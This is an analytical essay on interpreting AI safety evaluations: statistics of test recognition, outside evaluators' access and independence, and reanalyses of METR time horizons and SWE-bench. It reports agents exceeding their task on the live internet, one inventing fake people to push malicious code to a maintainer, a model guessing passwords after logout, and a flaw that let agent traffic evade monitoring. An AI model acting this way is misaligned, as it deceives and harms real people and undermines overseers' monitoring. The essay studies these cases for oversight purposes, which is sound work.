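A reader can calculate how much recognition could matter. Let a be the share of test runs that the model recognises, r the failure rate in the whole test, w the failure rate in recognised runs and u the failure rate in the others. Then r = a × w + (1 − a) × u. The rate u is highest if the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so that w is zero:

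highest possible u = r / (1 − a)

If there were no failures at all, only the unrecognised runs count as evidence, and the 3/n rule becomes 3/(n × (1 − a)):

| Share of runs recognised | Failure rate multiplied by | Upper limit after 1,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.3% |
| 9.8% | 1.1 | 0.33% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 10 | 3% |

Even if the model recognises half of the runs as tests, the failure rate in the other half is at most twice the measured rate. Recognition becomes a serious statistical problem only when the model recognises nearly every run. If it recognises all of them, the formula gives no upper limit and the test is no longer evidence about situations the model doesn't recognise as tests. Applying the 90% recognition rate to AISI's continuation test would raise Opus 5's failure rate from 0.13% to about 1.3%, still far below Mythos 5's uncorrected 13.6%.

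The calculation assumes that a is correct, but nobody can measure a directly. The unrecognised runs may also be milder than the recognised ones and offer less opportunity to misbehave, because a model is more likely to become suspicious of a dramatic scenario with an obvious temptation. In that case, u could be lower than the failure rate in a real dramatic situation.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. A model that treats the people in a scenario as fictional may be more likely to deceive them, in which case the test overstates the risk. Anthropic quotes AISI's conclusion that it can't be confident that good performance on its tests represents behaviour in deployment.

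### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, AISI found that agents in one of its evaluations had been attacking real people and organisations, as OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face earlier that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of them, an agent took actions on the live internet that went beyond the task. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented fake people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

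Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, and if the runs were independent, the 95% Wilson interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%. (AISI counted 19 actions in those ten runs, but dividing 19 by 122 wouldn't give a share of anything.) The average hides a large difference between models. Since both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were in a single run, the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95% interval |
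|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |

The 8.2% therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. The zero for the other five models is weak evidence that they are safe, because they averaged only nine runs each. A model that did this a quarter of the time would still have about a 7.5% chance of nine clean runs.

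The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions came mostly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs might not have involved misbehavior if an earlier run hadn't left this material. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval for the overall rate would widen to about 3.6% to 17.8%, but readers can't tell from the published counts whether 61 is the right number.

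Even with a wider interval, the result wouldn't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. It also didn't tell the agents to avoid the open internet or to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions.

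Customers mostly don't ask for help with nearly impossible hacking challenges, and the models they use have the filters on, so the rate of this behaviour in ordinary use is presumably much lower than 8.2%. We can't tell from the 122 runs how much lower, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. To find out which conditions mattered, somebody would have to change them one at a time, for instance by repeating the runs with correct prompts and an explicit instruction to stay within the simulated network. The faulty prompts can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the information they needed.

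The result is more relevant to AI companies and testers who run powerful models with few restrictions, since their conditions are closer to AISI's. One run is also enough to disprove any claim that these models never deceive real people unless told to. The technical report that Willison quotes says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, and the agent seems to have chosen its main target by mistake, after searching for keywords from the challenge. Its behaviour is less sinister if it thought the project was part of the exercise, but the effect on the maintainer would have been the same.

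### What "very low" commits a developer to

Developers usually summarise all this evidence in words. For Opus 5, Anthropic rates the risk that its models' misaligned actions will substantially enable significantly harmful outcomes as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". This rating covers serious harm, so it doesn't imply a low rate of minor misbehaviour. For example, an early version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic reports this incident but doesn't consider occasional actions of this kind a significant risk, so they could become ten times as common without contradicting the rating.

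The wording of Anthropic's risk ratings has changed little as its models have become more capable. In a review of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of misaligned autonomous actions. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic says the risk was higher after Mythos Preview, but the rating for Opus 5 is still "very low". The definitions vary a little between these documents, so the ratings aren't precisely comparable, but "very low" evidently covers a wide range of risk, as the rating for Claude Sonnet 5 also showed.

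Without a number, a reader can't tell how wide a range of risks "very low" covers. It could mean a 1% chance of disaster per year or a 0.01% chance. Over ten years, the first adds up to almost 10% and the second to 0.1%, and most people would want very different precautions against them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change avoids this problem by giving its terms numerical ranges, such as "very unlikely" for anything up to 10%. Anthropic describes the catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons as "low but still not negligible" for Opus 5. This sounds worse than "very low", but without a common scale a reader can't be sure that it is, or by how much.

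Because the rating gives no number, almost nothing that could happen would prove it wrong. Even a disaster would be compatible with a very low risk and bad luck. A fair objection to giving a number is that "0.3% per year" might look like a measurement when it was really a guess, since nobody has observed enough AI disasters to estimate their frequency. But a range such as "between 0.01% and 1% per year" would admit the uncertainty and still exclude some levels of risk.

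It is easier to hold Anthropic to the comparisons and reasons it gives for the label than to the label itself. It bases the label for Opus 5 on three claims: that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, that its alignment properties are no more worrying, and that its ability to act covertly doesn't reduce confidence in the assessment. Tests can contradict each of these. In one test, Anthropic instructs the model to complete a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Opus 5 succeeds about 4 to 5% of the time under realistic conditions, more often than earlier Opus models but much less often than Mythos Preview. If a later model did better than Mythos Preview and kept the same label, Anthropic would have to give a new reason for the label.

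## Weighing reports from people who saw different evidence

Readers of Anthropic's system card can't check the transcripts and monitoring logs behind a rating such as "very low". An outside evaluator sometimes can, and if it agrees, readers have more reason to believe the rating. The strength of that reason depends on what the evaluator saw and whether it could have published a different conclusion.

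### Who sees what

Access varies widely, even among evaluators working with the same company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story from October 2026, reports three tiers of access at Anthropic. METR has the highest, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, has the lowest. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes the terms of its work at OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

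| Who | What they see | What they may publish | Who can edit or delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything, including item-level results and internal use | Whatever it likes, beyond what the law requires | Nobody outside |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Findings on risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
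| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts | Results on released models only | OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves | Anthropic |
| A government institute | Models before release, sometimes with safeguards off | Its own reports | The government, and the developer if their agreement allows it |
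| A reviewer of an unredacted report | The full report and answers to questions | A review without the secret parts | The developer can request redactions |
| A paying user | The model as sold | Anything they find | Nobody, though the developer can close the account |
| A reader of the public summary | Scores, rates and verdicts | Anything | Nobody |

People who see more of the evidence usually have less freedom to publish. METR is an exception at Anthropic, where it has both deep access and a right to publish. Regulators may see little more than the public does. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that regulators can't observe a model's capabilities directly and have to act on public results, incident reports and news coverage.

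Evaluators also need enough time to make use of their access. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four, according to a disclosure that NPR describes. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The think tank IAPS argues in *Evaluation Awareness* that METR, Apollo Research and the US government's testing centre lack the time and access to test models rigorously.

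### How much to update on a clean report

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some serious problem. If it does, an evaluator will find the problem 60% of the time and be able to publish it 80% of the time. If the model is sound, the evaluator will give it a clean report 95% of the time. These figures are invented to illustrate which quantities matter.

If there is a problem, the evaluator publishes it with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the reader still sees a clean report with probability 0.52. After a clean report, the chance of a problem is

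0.10 × 0.52 / (0.10 × 0.52 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 5.7%

The clean report cuts the 10% chance of a serious problem by a little under half. A report of a serious problem would have raised that chance to about 52%, so bad news from this evaluator should change a reader's estimate much more than good news.

Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Chance of a problem after a clean report |
|---|---|
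| As above | 5.7% |
| The evaluator finds 90% of problems | 3.2% |
| It finds only 30% | 8.2% |
| It can always publish | 4.5% |
| It can publish only 40% of the time | 8.2% |

Halving the chance that an evaluator finds a problem weakens the reassurance from a clean report exactly as much as halving the chance that it publishes what it finds. An evaluator with excellent access but no right to publish bad news can't reassure the public at all, because its report would look the same whether or not it found a problem.

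The calculation assumes that a blocked finding looks like a clean report. If the evaluator publishes nothing instead, the reader has to interpret its silence. A right to complain can help readers tell a blocked finding from a clean report. METR can publicly question Anthropic's redactions without revealing what they cover, and Transluce can disclose if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. If an evaluator would always use this right, a clean report without a complaint brings the chance down to 4.5%, the same as if it could publish everything. A complaint reveals very little about the developer's trade secrets, so refusing to grant the right would look bad.

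### When a second report adds little

A second clean report lowers the chance that the model has a problem from 5.7% to 3.2% if its errors are independent of the first report's. But if the second evaluator only rereads the first evaluator's results and reaches the same conclusion, the chance stays at 5.7%, because the second report would have been clean even if the first evaluator had missed a problem.

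Most second reports fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose no outside test can detect a quarter of serious problems, perhaps because the model recognises the tests and behaves well, and each evaluator finds 80% of the rest. Each evaluator still finds 60% overall, so the chance of a serious problem after one clean report is still 5.7%. But after two clean reports it is 4.1% instead of 3.2%, and after four it is 3.5% instead of 1%.

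Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness is a reason to give outside evaluators deeper access, including to a model's internals. Apollo evaluates models itself, so it benefits if companies agree. But the example supports its argument, because a fifth evaluator with the same kind of test would hardly lower the risk, while one who could look inside the model might find what the others had missed.

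### Why informed people still disagree

Honest experts can know each other's conclusions and still disagree. In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that under certain conditions they must agree. Two people must update their beliefs correctly on the evidence they see and have a common prior, which means that they would have assigned the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. Their current probabilities for a claim must also be common knowledge, which means that both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. The two probabilities are then equal, even if the evidence behind them is different.

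The idea behind the theorem is that an opinion is evidence. If an evaluator puts the chance of a problem at 20% and a developer puts it at 1%, each should consider what the other has seen and revise their own estimate.

Neither condition holds for AI risk. Developers and their critics don't have a common prior, because they start with different estimates of how likely advanced AI is to be dangerous. If one reader starts at 10% and another at 40%, and both accept all the assumptions above about the evaluator, the same clean report lowers their estimates to 5.7% and 27%. Neither has made a mistake, and more reports of this kind would bring their estimates together only slowly.

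The two sides' conclusions aren't common knowledge either, because both usually state them in words such as "very low" rather than as numbers. The theorem requires people to share only their conclusions, so secrecy about evidence is a smaller obstacle than it seems. In 1982, the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two people with a common prior will eventually agree if they keep telling each other their updated probabilities. Anthropic and METR could exchange and publish probabilities without revealing trade secrets.

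### METR's reviews of developers' claims

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an outsider with unusual access can add. The first, METR (2025), covered a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR received the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

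In March, METR (2026) published its review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR again had the unredacted text and an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR later disclosed that the text included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR also assessed the redactions, which readers of the public version can't do.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about whether Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough to detect bad behaviour. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it noted some minor misbehaviour the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. It admitted that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

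METR (2026) was more critical when, in May, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

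METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is good evidence that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic's argument was sound. If Anthropic used the same survey to clear a stronger model, METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 wouldn't support that conclusion. In both 2026 reviews, METR also relied on what had happened since the release, which Anthropic couldn't have known when it decided to release the model. Readers could see for themselves that no disaster had happened, so they shouldn't count that evidence again because METR mentions it.

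METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a different weakness. It relied partly on assurances from OpenAI, so its conclusions are only as reliable as those assurances. If a reader thinks the assurances are 90% likely to be true, and that the report would be uninformative if they were false, a clean report lowers the chance of a problem from 10% to about 6.2%, instead of the 5.7% it would reach if the assurances were certain. The difference is small, but it is larger if a developer is more likely to give a false assurance when it has something to hide.

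### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work within a company and have access much like an employee's to its internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one, changing a single setting caused the software to misclassify an agent's traffic, which made monitoring much less likely. METR said this flaw would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

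The second case was the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would keep editorial control and disclose whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. The paper argues that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. The March case is a good argument for access, since an outsider testing the model through its public interface would not have found that flaw. But two short projects can't show how well a permanent arrangement would work, or whether evaluators who spend years in the same office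 stay critical.

Developers also have good reason to worry about leaks, since evaluators may later work for a competitor or be hacked. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

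Anthropic has come closer to its pledge. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems by 15 October, and Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. METR's other researchers can't see this team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else. Only METR has this level of access. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though a source told the agency that Anthropic had since become more open.

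On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

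NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In the text reposted by Head Topics, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

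Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He is right about that at least for Transluce, which says its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce's six weeks of access start in early December, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access it requests. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined.

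The most important restriction is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but if it found that the model deceives its developers, Transluce couldn't mention this in its public report. A clean report therefore shouldn't change anyone's opinion of OpenAI's unreleased models, even though such models carried out the Hugging Face attack. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the company's managers will see them.

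### Do companies act on the findings?

A developer may not fix a problem after it is published. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public responses to outside evaluations, using 1,120 findings from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings that might indicate a safety hazard, and 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Governments took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

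The study shows that a reader who learns of a problem from an outside report usually can't find out whether it still exists. The 86% doesn't show that companies ignored these findings, because a measure counted as a response only if it was public and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that quietly retrained its model would count as not having responded. Companies may also fix many problems before the evaluator publishes, in which case there might be no adverse finding to count.

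### What evaluators disclose about themselves

To use the calculation above, a reader needs to know what access the evaluator had and how independent it was. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in 20 evaluation reports that developers and outside evaluators published between 2023 and early 2025. They scored the reports from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which includes how the evaluators were chosen and who paid them.

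Only three of the 20 reports had any information on integrity, and developers wrote all three. The seven reports from METR, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had none. The scores measure only what the reports disclosed, so a fully independent evaluator could score zero. Practice has also improved since then, as the disclosures by SecureBio and Transluce show.

Stephen Casper of the Harvard Kennedy School is an author of *Audit Cards*, the Belfer Center study and the paper on embedded assessments. Each contains new material, but readers shouldn't count their support for stronger outside scrutiny as three independent opinions.

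### Conflicts of interest

According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. METR shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and some METR staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies.

Accenture's conflict of interest is commercial, since it earns money by installing Claude for its clients and so has an obvious reason to want Claude to look safe. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the consulting firm would evaluate its models and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced that the two were forming a business group built around Claude and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use it.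 Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

The defence of such evaluators is that few people have both the necessary expertise and no ties to the industry. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so it doesn't need their money. Its serious published criticism of Anthropic's reasoning is better evidence of independence than a disclosure form. But it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion all three times, and the companies still choose who may evaluate them.

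Readers should trust an evaluator's favorable reports less and its unfavorable ones more when it has a conflict of interest. If a friendly evaluator publishes only 40% of the serious problems it finds, a clean report lowers the chance of a problem only to 8.2%. But if it also wrongly reports a serious problem in only 1% of sound models, a report of a serious problem raises the chance to 73%, compared with 52% for the original evaluator.

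### Questions to ask about an outside report

1. Which model and version did the evaluator examine, and does the developer use a stronger one internally?
2. What did the evaluator ask to see, and what did the developer refuse?
3. How many working days did it have?
4. Which facts did it take on the developer's word?
5. How often would its methods find a serious problem? A developer could measure this by planting some problems on purpose.
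6. Could it have published a serious problem, and if not, could it have told readers that somebody had stopped it?
7. Does it have new evidence, or has it reread the developer's?
8. Who chose the evaluator, who paid it, and what would it lose by annoying the developer?
9. Does it agree with the developer's argument, or only with the conclusion?

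## Reanalysing and rerunning published evaluations

Most readers will never get an evaluator's access, but they can still check a good deal of what a developer publishes. There are five kinds of check, listed here from the least access needed to the most:

1. arithmetic on the published tables
2. reanalysis of item-level results
3. an audit of the test items
4. a rerun through the model's public interface
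5. reading the transcripts

Checking the arithmetic, rerunning the evaluation and checking the answer key can each reveal problems that the others miss. For example, a score can be calculated correctly, and a rerun can reproduce it exactly, even if half of the answer key is wrong.

### Arithmetic on a published table

Reed and colleagues mention that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test with 33 questions about biological weapons. A model that answers each question once can score 78.8% (26 right) or 81.8% (27 right), but not 80%, because that would take 26.4 right answers. Psychologists use this check, called the GRIM test, to find impossible averages in published papers.

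Suppose a developer did report 80% on a test like this. There are several innocent explanations:

- It averaged five runs, in which the model got 132 of 165 answers right. That is exactly 80%.
- It averaged two runs with 53 of 66 answers right, and rounded 80.3% to 80%.
- It dropped three faulty questions, and the model got 24 of the other 30 right.
- It gave partial credit, which makes almost any score possible.

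A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask the developer how it calculated the score. The most common mistake is to treat a mismatch as proof of an error, or even of fraud.

A small mismatch of this kind appeared in September 2026, when the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The tier has 43 problems, and 42 out of 43 rounds to 97.7%. Perhaps one problem didn't count, since 41 out of 42 is 97.6%, or someone truncated the score instead of rounding it. Astra missed one problem under either explanation, so the mismatch hardly matters.

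The check works best on small tests. If a developer reports scores to one decimal place, one run on 33 questions can produce only about 3% of the figures that format allows, so a random typo would almost always be noticeable. A run on 500 questions can produce about half of them, and a run on 1,000 can produce them all.

Arithmetic can show that a description is incomplete or inconsistent, but it can't confirm that an achievable score is correct. Some inconsistencies are trivial. Reuel and colleagues report 101,843 results and 10 interviews in their abstract, but 101,955 and 12 in the body of the paper. They probably forgot to update the abstract, and none of their conclusions depends on the difference.

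### Reanalysing METR's time horizons

An outsider with item-level results can redo the steps that turned them into a headline number. METR's time horizons are the best example, because METR publishes its data and analysis code and keeps a dated list of changes on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page.

METR fits a curve to each model's results, where t is the time a skilled person needs for a task:

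chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The 50% time horizon is h, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon depends on both h and β, and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β).

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it estimated β. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty on β², which made every curve flatter than the data justified. Most of METR's tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a flatter curve through the same results falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older models. It also generally raised the 80% horizons. If horizons double about every four months, a 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress.

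In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR went on to test its other assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon at the time and was the most sensitive to them:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Published method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| The same β for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
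| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

The slope matters so much because a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizons as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although these hypothetical results are strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

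Almost all of the drop on private tasks came from excluding four public AI research tasks in RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded on them in 86 to 100% of runs, and the earlier Opus 4.5 in 0 to 50%. METR thinks Opus 4.6 is good at this type of task. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on these tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. If METR is right, the private-only figure is no more accurate than the published one. The gap between the two figures still shows that four tasks can add several hours to a horizon.

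The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the task's true length. When nobody had completed a task, a researcher guessed its length, and METR estimates that 80% of those guesses are within a factor of four. Most of the longest tasks have guessed lengths. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. To estimate how these errors affect the horizons, METR added more noise to the times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to zero noise. METR puts little trust in the result and can't rule out any adjustment to leading models' horizons from nothing to a 60% cut.

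The most common mistake with a reanalysis is to treat one alternative figure as the correction. Someone could use a defensible method to publish 5 hours 20 minutes to embarrass METR, or 12 hours to advertise Opus 4.6. It is better to choose the method that best predicts results that weren't used to fit it. METR tested this by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results. Using the same β for every model gave the best predictions, so about 8 hours is probably a better estimate than 12.

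### What outsiders found in the same data

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned a different assumption, that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of their human time increases. They allowed the rate of increase to vary, and found that difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than the same-β version of METR's method on all 12 of their measures. Horizons between 2 and 15 minutes changed most, and some moved outside METR's original 95% intervals.

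They also calculated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons. So METR's chart may be a good record of how fast ability has grown, even where the number of minutes is wrong.

Repeated runs contained less information than they appeared to. A model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent given the task's length. METR's tracker gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of the tasks around that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest, rather than having an even chance on each.

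The philosopher Toby Ord and others fitted curves like METR's and concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves can't support this conclusion. Suppose an agent has a 10% risk of failing in each hour on half of all tasks, and a 90% risk on the other half. It succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks ((0.9² + 0.1²)/2). The risk of failure seems to drop from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second, even though it stays constant within every task, because the agent fails most of the hard tasks in the first hour.

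Running each task twice can distinguish the two explanations, if Zhao's assumptions hold. With a constant risk, two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task, and in the example both are 41%. In METR's older data, two successes on a task were more likely than one success on a task twice as long for all five frontier models Zhao examined. This is the opposite of what Ord's conclusion implies, and could mean that the risk rises during a task or that human time is a poor measure of difficulty. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The question remains open, but investigating it this way requires the outcome of each run, which the published curves don't show.

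Other critics have focused on how little data there is. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, and that these tasks decided the results for the best models of 2025. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, though Sonnet was obviously more capable. The intervals are wide, but METR calculates each one separately, and a paired comparison could still show a clear difference.

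### What survived

Growth remained rapid in every reanalysis. GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. Reaching 12 hours from there takes about seven and a half doublings, and reaching 5 hours 20 minutes still takes more than six. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential trend either.

Forecasts held up less well under reanalysis. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a blogger's Bayesian reanalysis, fitted four growth curves to the data, including one that speeds up and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but they gave very different dates for when AI would manage tasks that take a month. A METR researcher replied that older data, back to 2019, would favour some curves over others. The blogger then refitted the curves to all the available data and got much the same result.

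The 80% horizon is also far too uncertain to quote to the nearest minute, partly because it has two reasonable definitions. One is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty. The other is the task length at which it completes 80% of all tasks, including unusually hard ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis estimated about 21 minutes with the first definition and 0.8 minutes with the second, while METR had reported about 15. A statistician who works with METR used the second definition in his own analysis, and his estimates for recent models were about twice as high as METR's.

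METR doesn't claim such precision, and in January 2026 it published a warning by one of the method's main authors that many people overstate how precise the measurements are (METR, 2026). All of these reanalyses use METR's tasks, so their agreement about growth isn't independent evidence that AI has improved as quickly at other work.

### Auditing the test items

Someone has to read a benchmark's questions to establish that they were fair, because no analysis of the outcomes can establish it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects, and a model gets credit if its code passes the problem's tests. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every problem they flagged.

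They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, requiring particular implementation details and rejecting many correct solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered things the problem hadn't asked for. These percentages pass the arithmetic check because they correspond to whole numbers of problems (82, 49 and 26).

OpenAI's audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, or 16.4%, are flawed. The most common mistake is to apply the audit's 59.4% figure to the whole benchmark. That figure is the share of flawed problems among the 138 audited. OpenAI picked those because a strong model often failed them, and impossible problems naturally end up in such a group. The audit didn't cover the other 362, but o3 solved those consistently, so their tests must accept at least some solutions.

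Even if only 16.4% of the problems are flawed, that changes what a high score means. A model that can't solve the 82 flawed problems can score at most 83.6%. If one model scores 80% and another 76%, and neither solves any flawed problem, they score 95.7% and 90.9% on the other 418, so the weaker model fails more than twice as many of those. A score well above 84% would be suspicious, since OpenAI considers the flawed problems extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. A model that passes many of them may have seen the solutions in training.

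An audit that checks only the problems a model failed is biased, because it can find flaws that lowered the score but will miss those that raised it, such as a test that accepts wrong code. An audit meant to correct a score should include a random sample of the problems the model passed.

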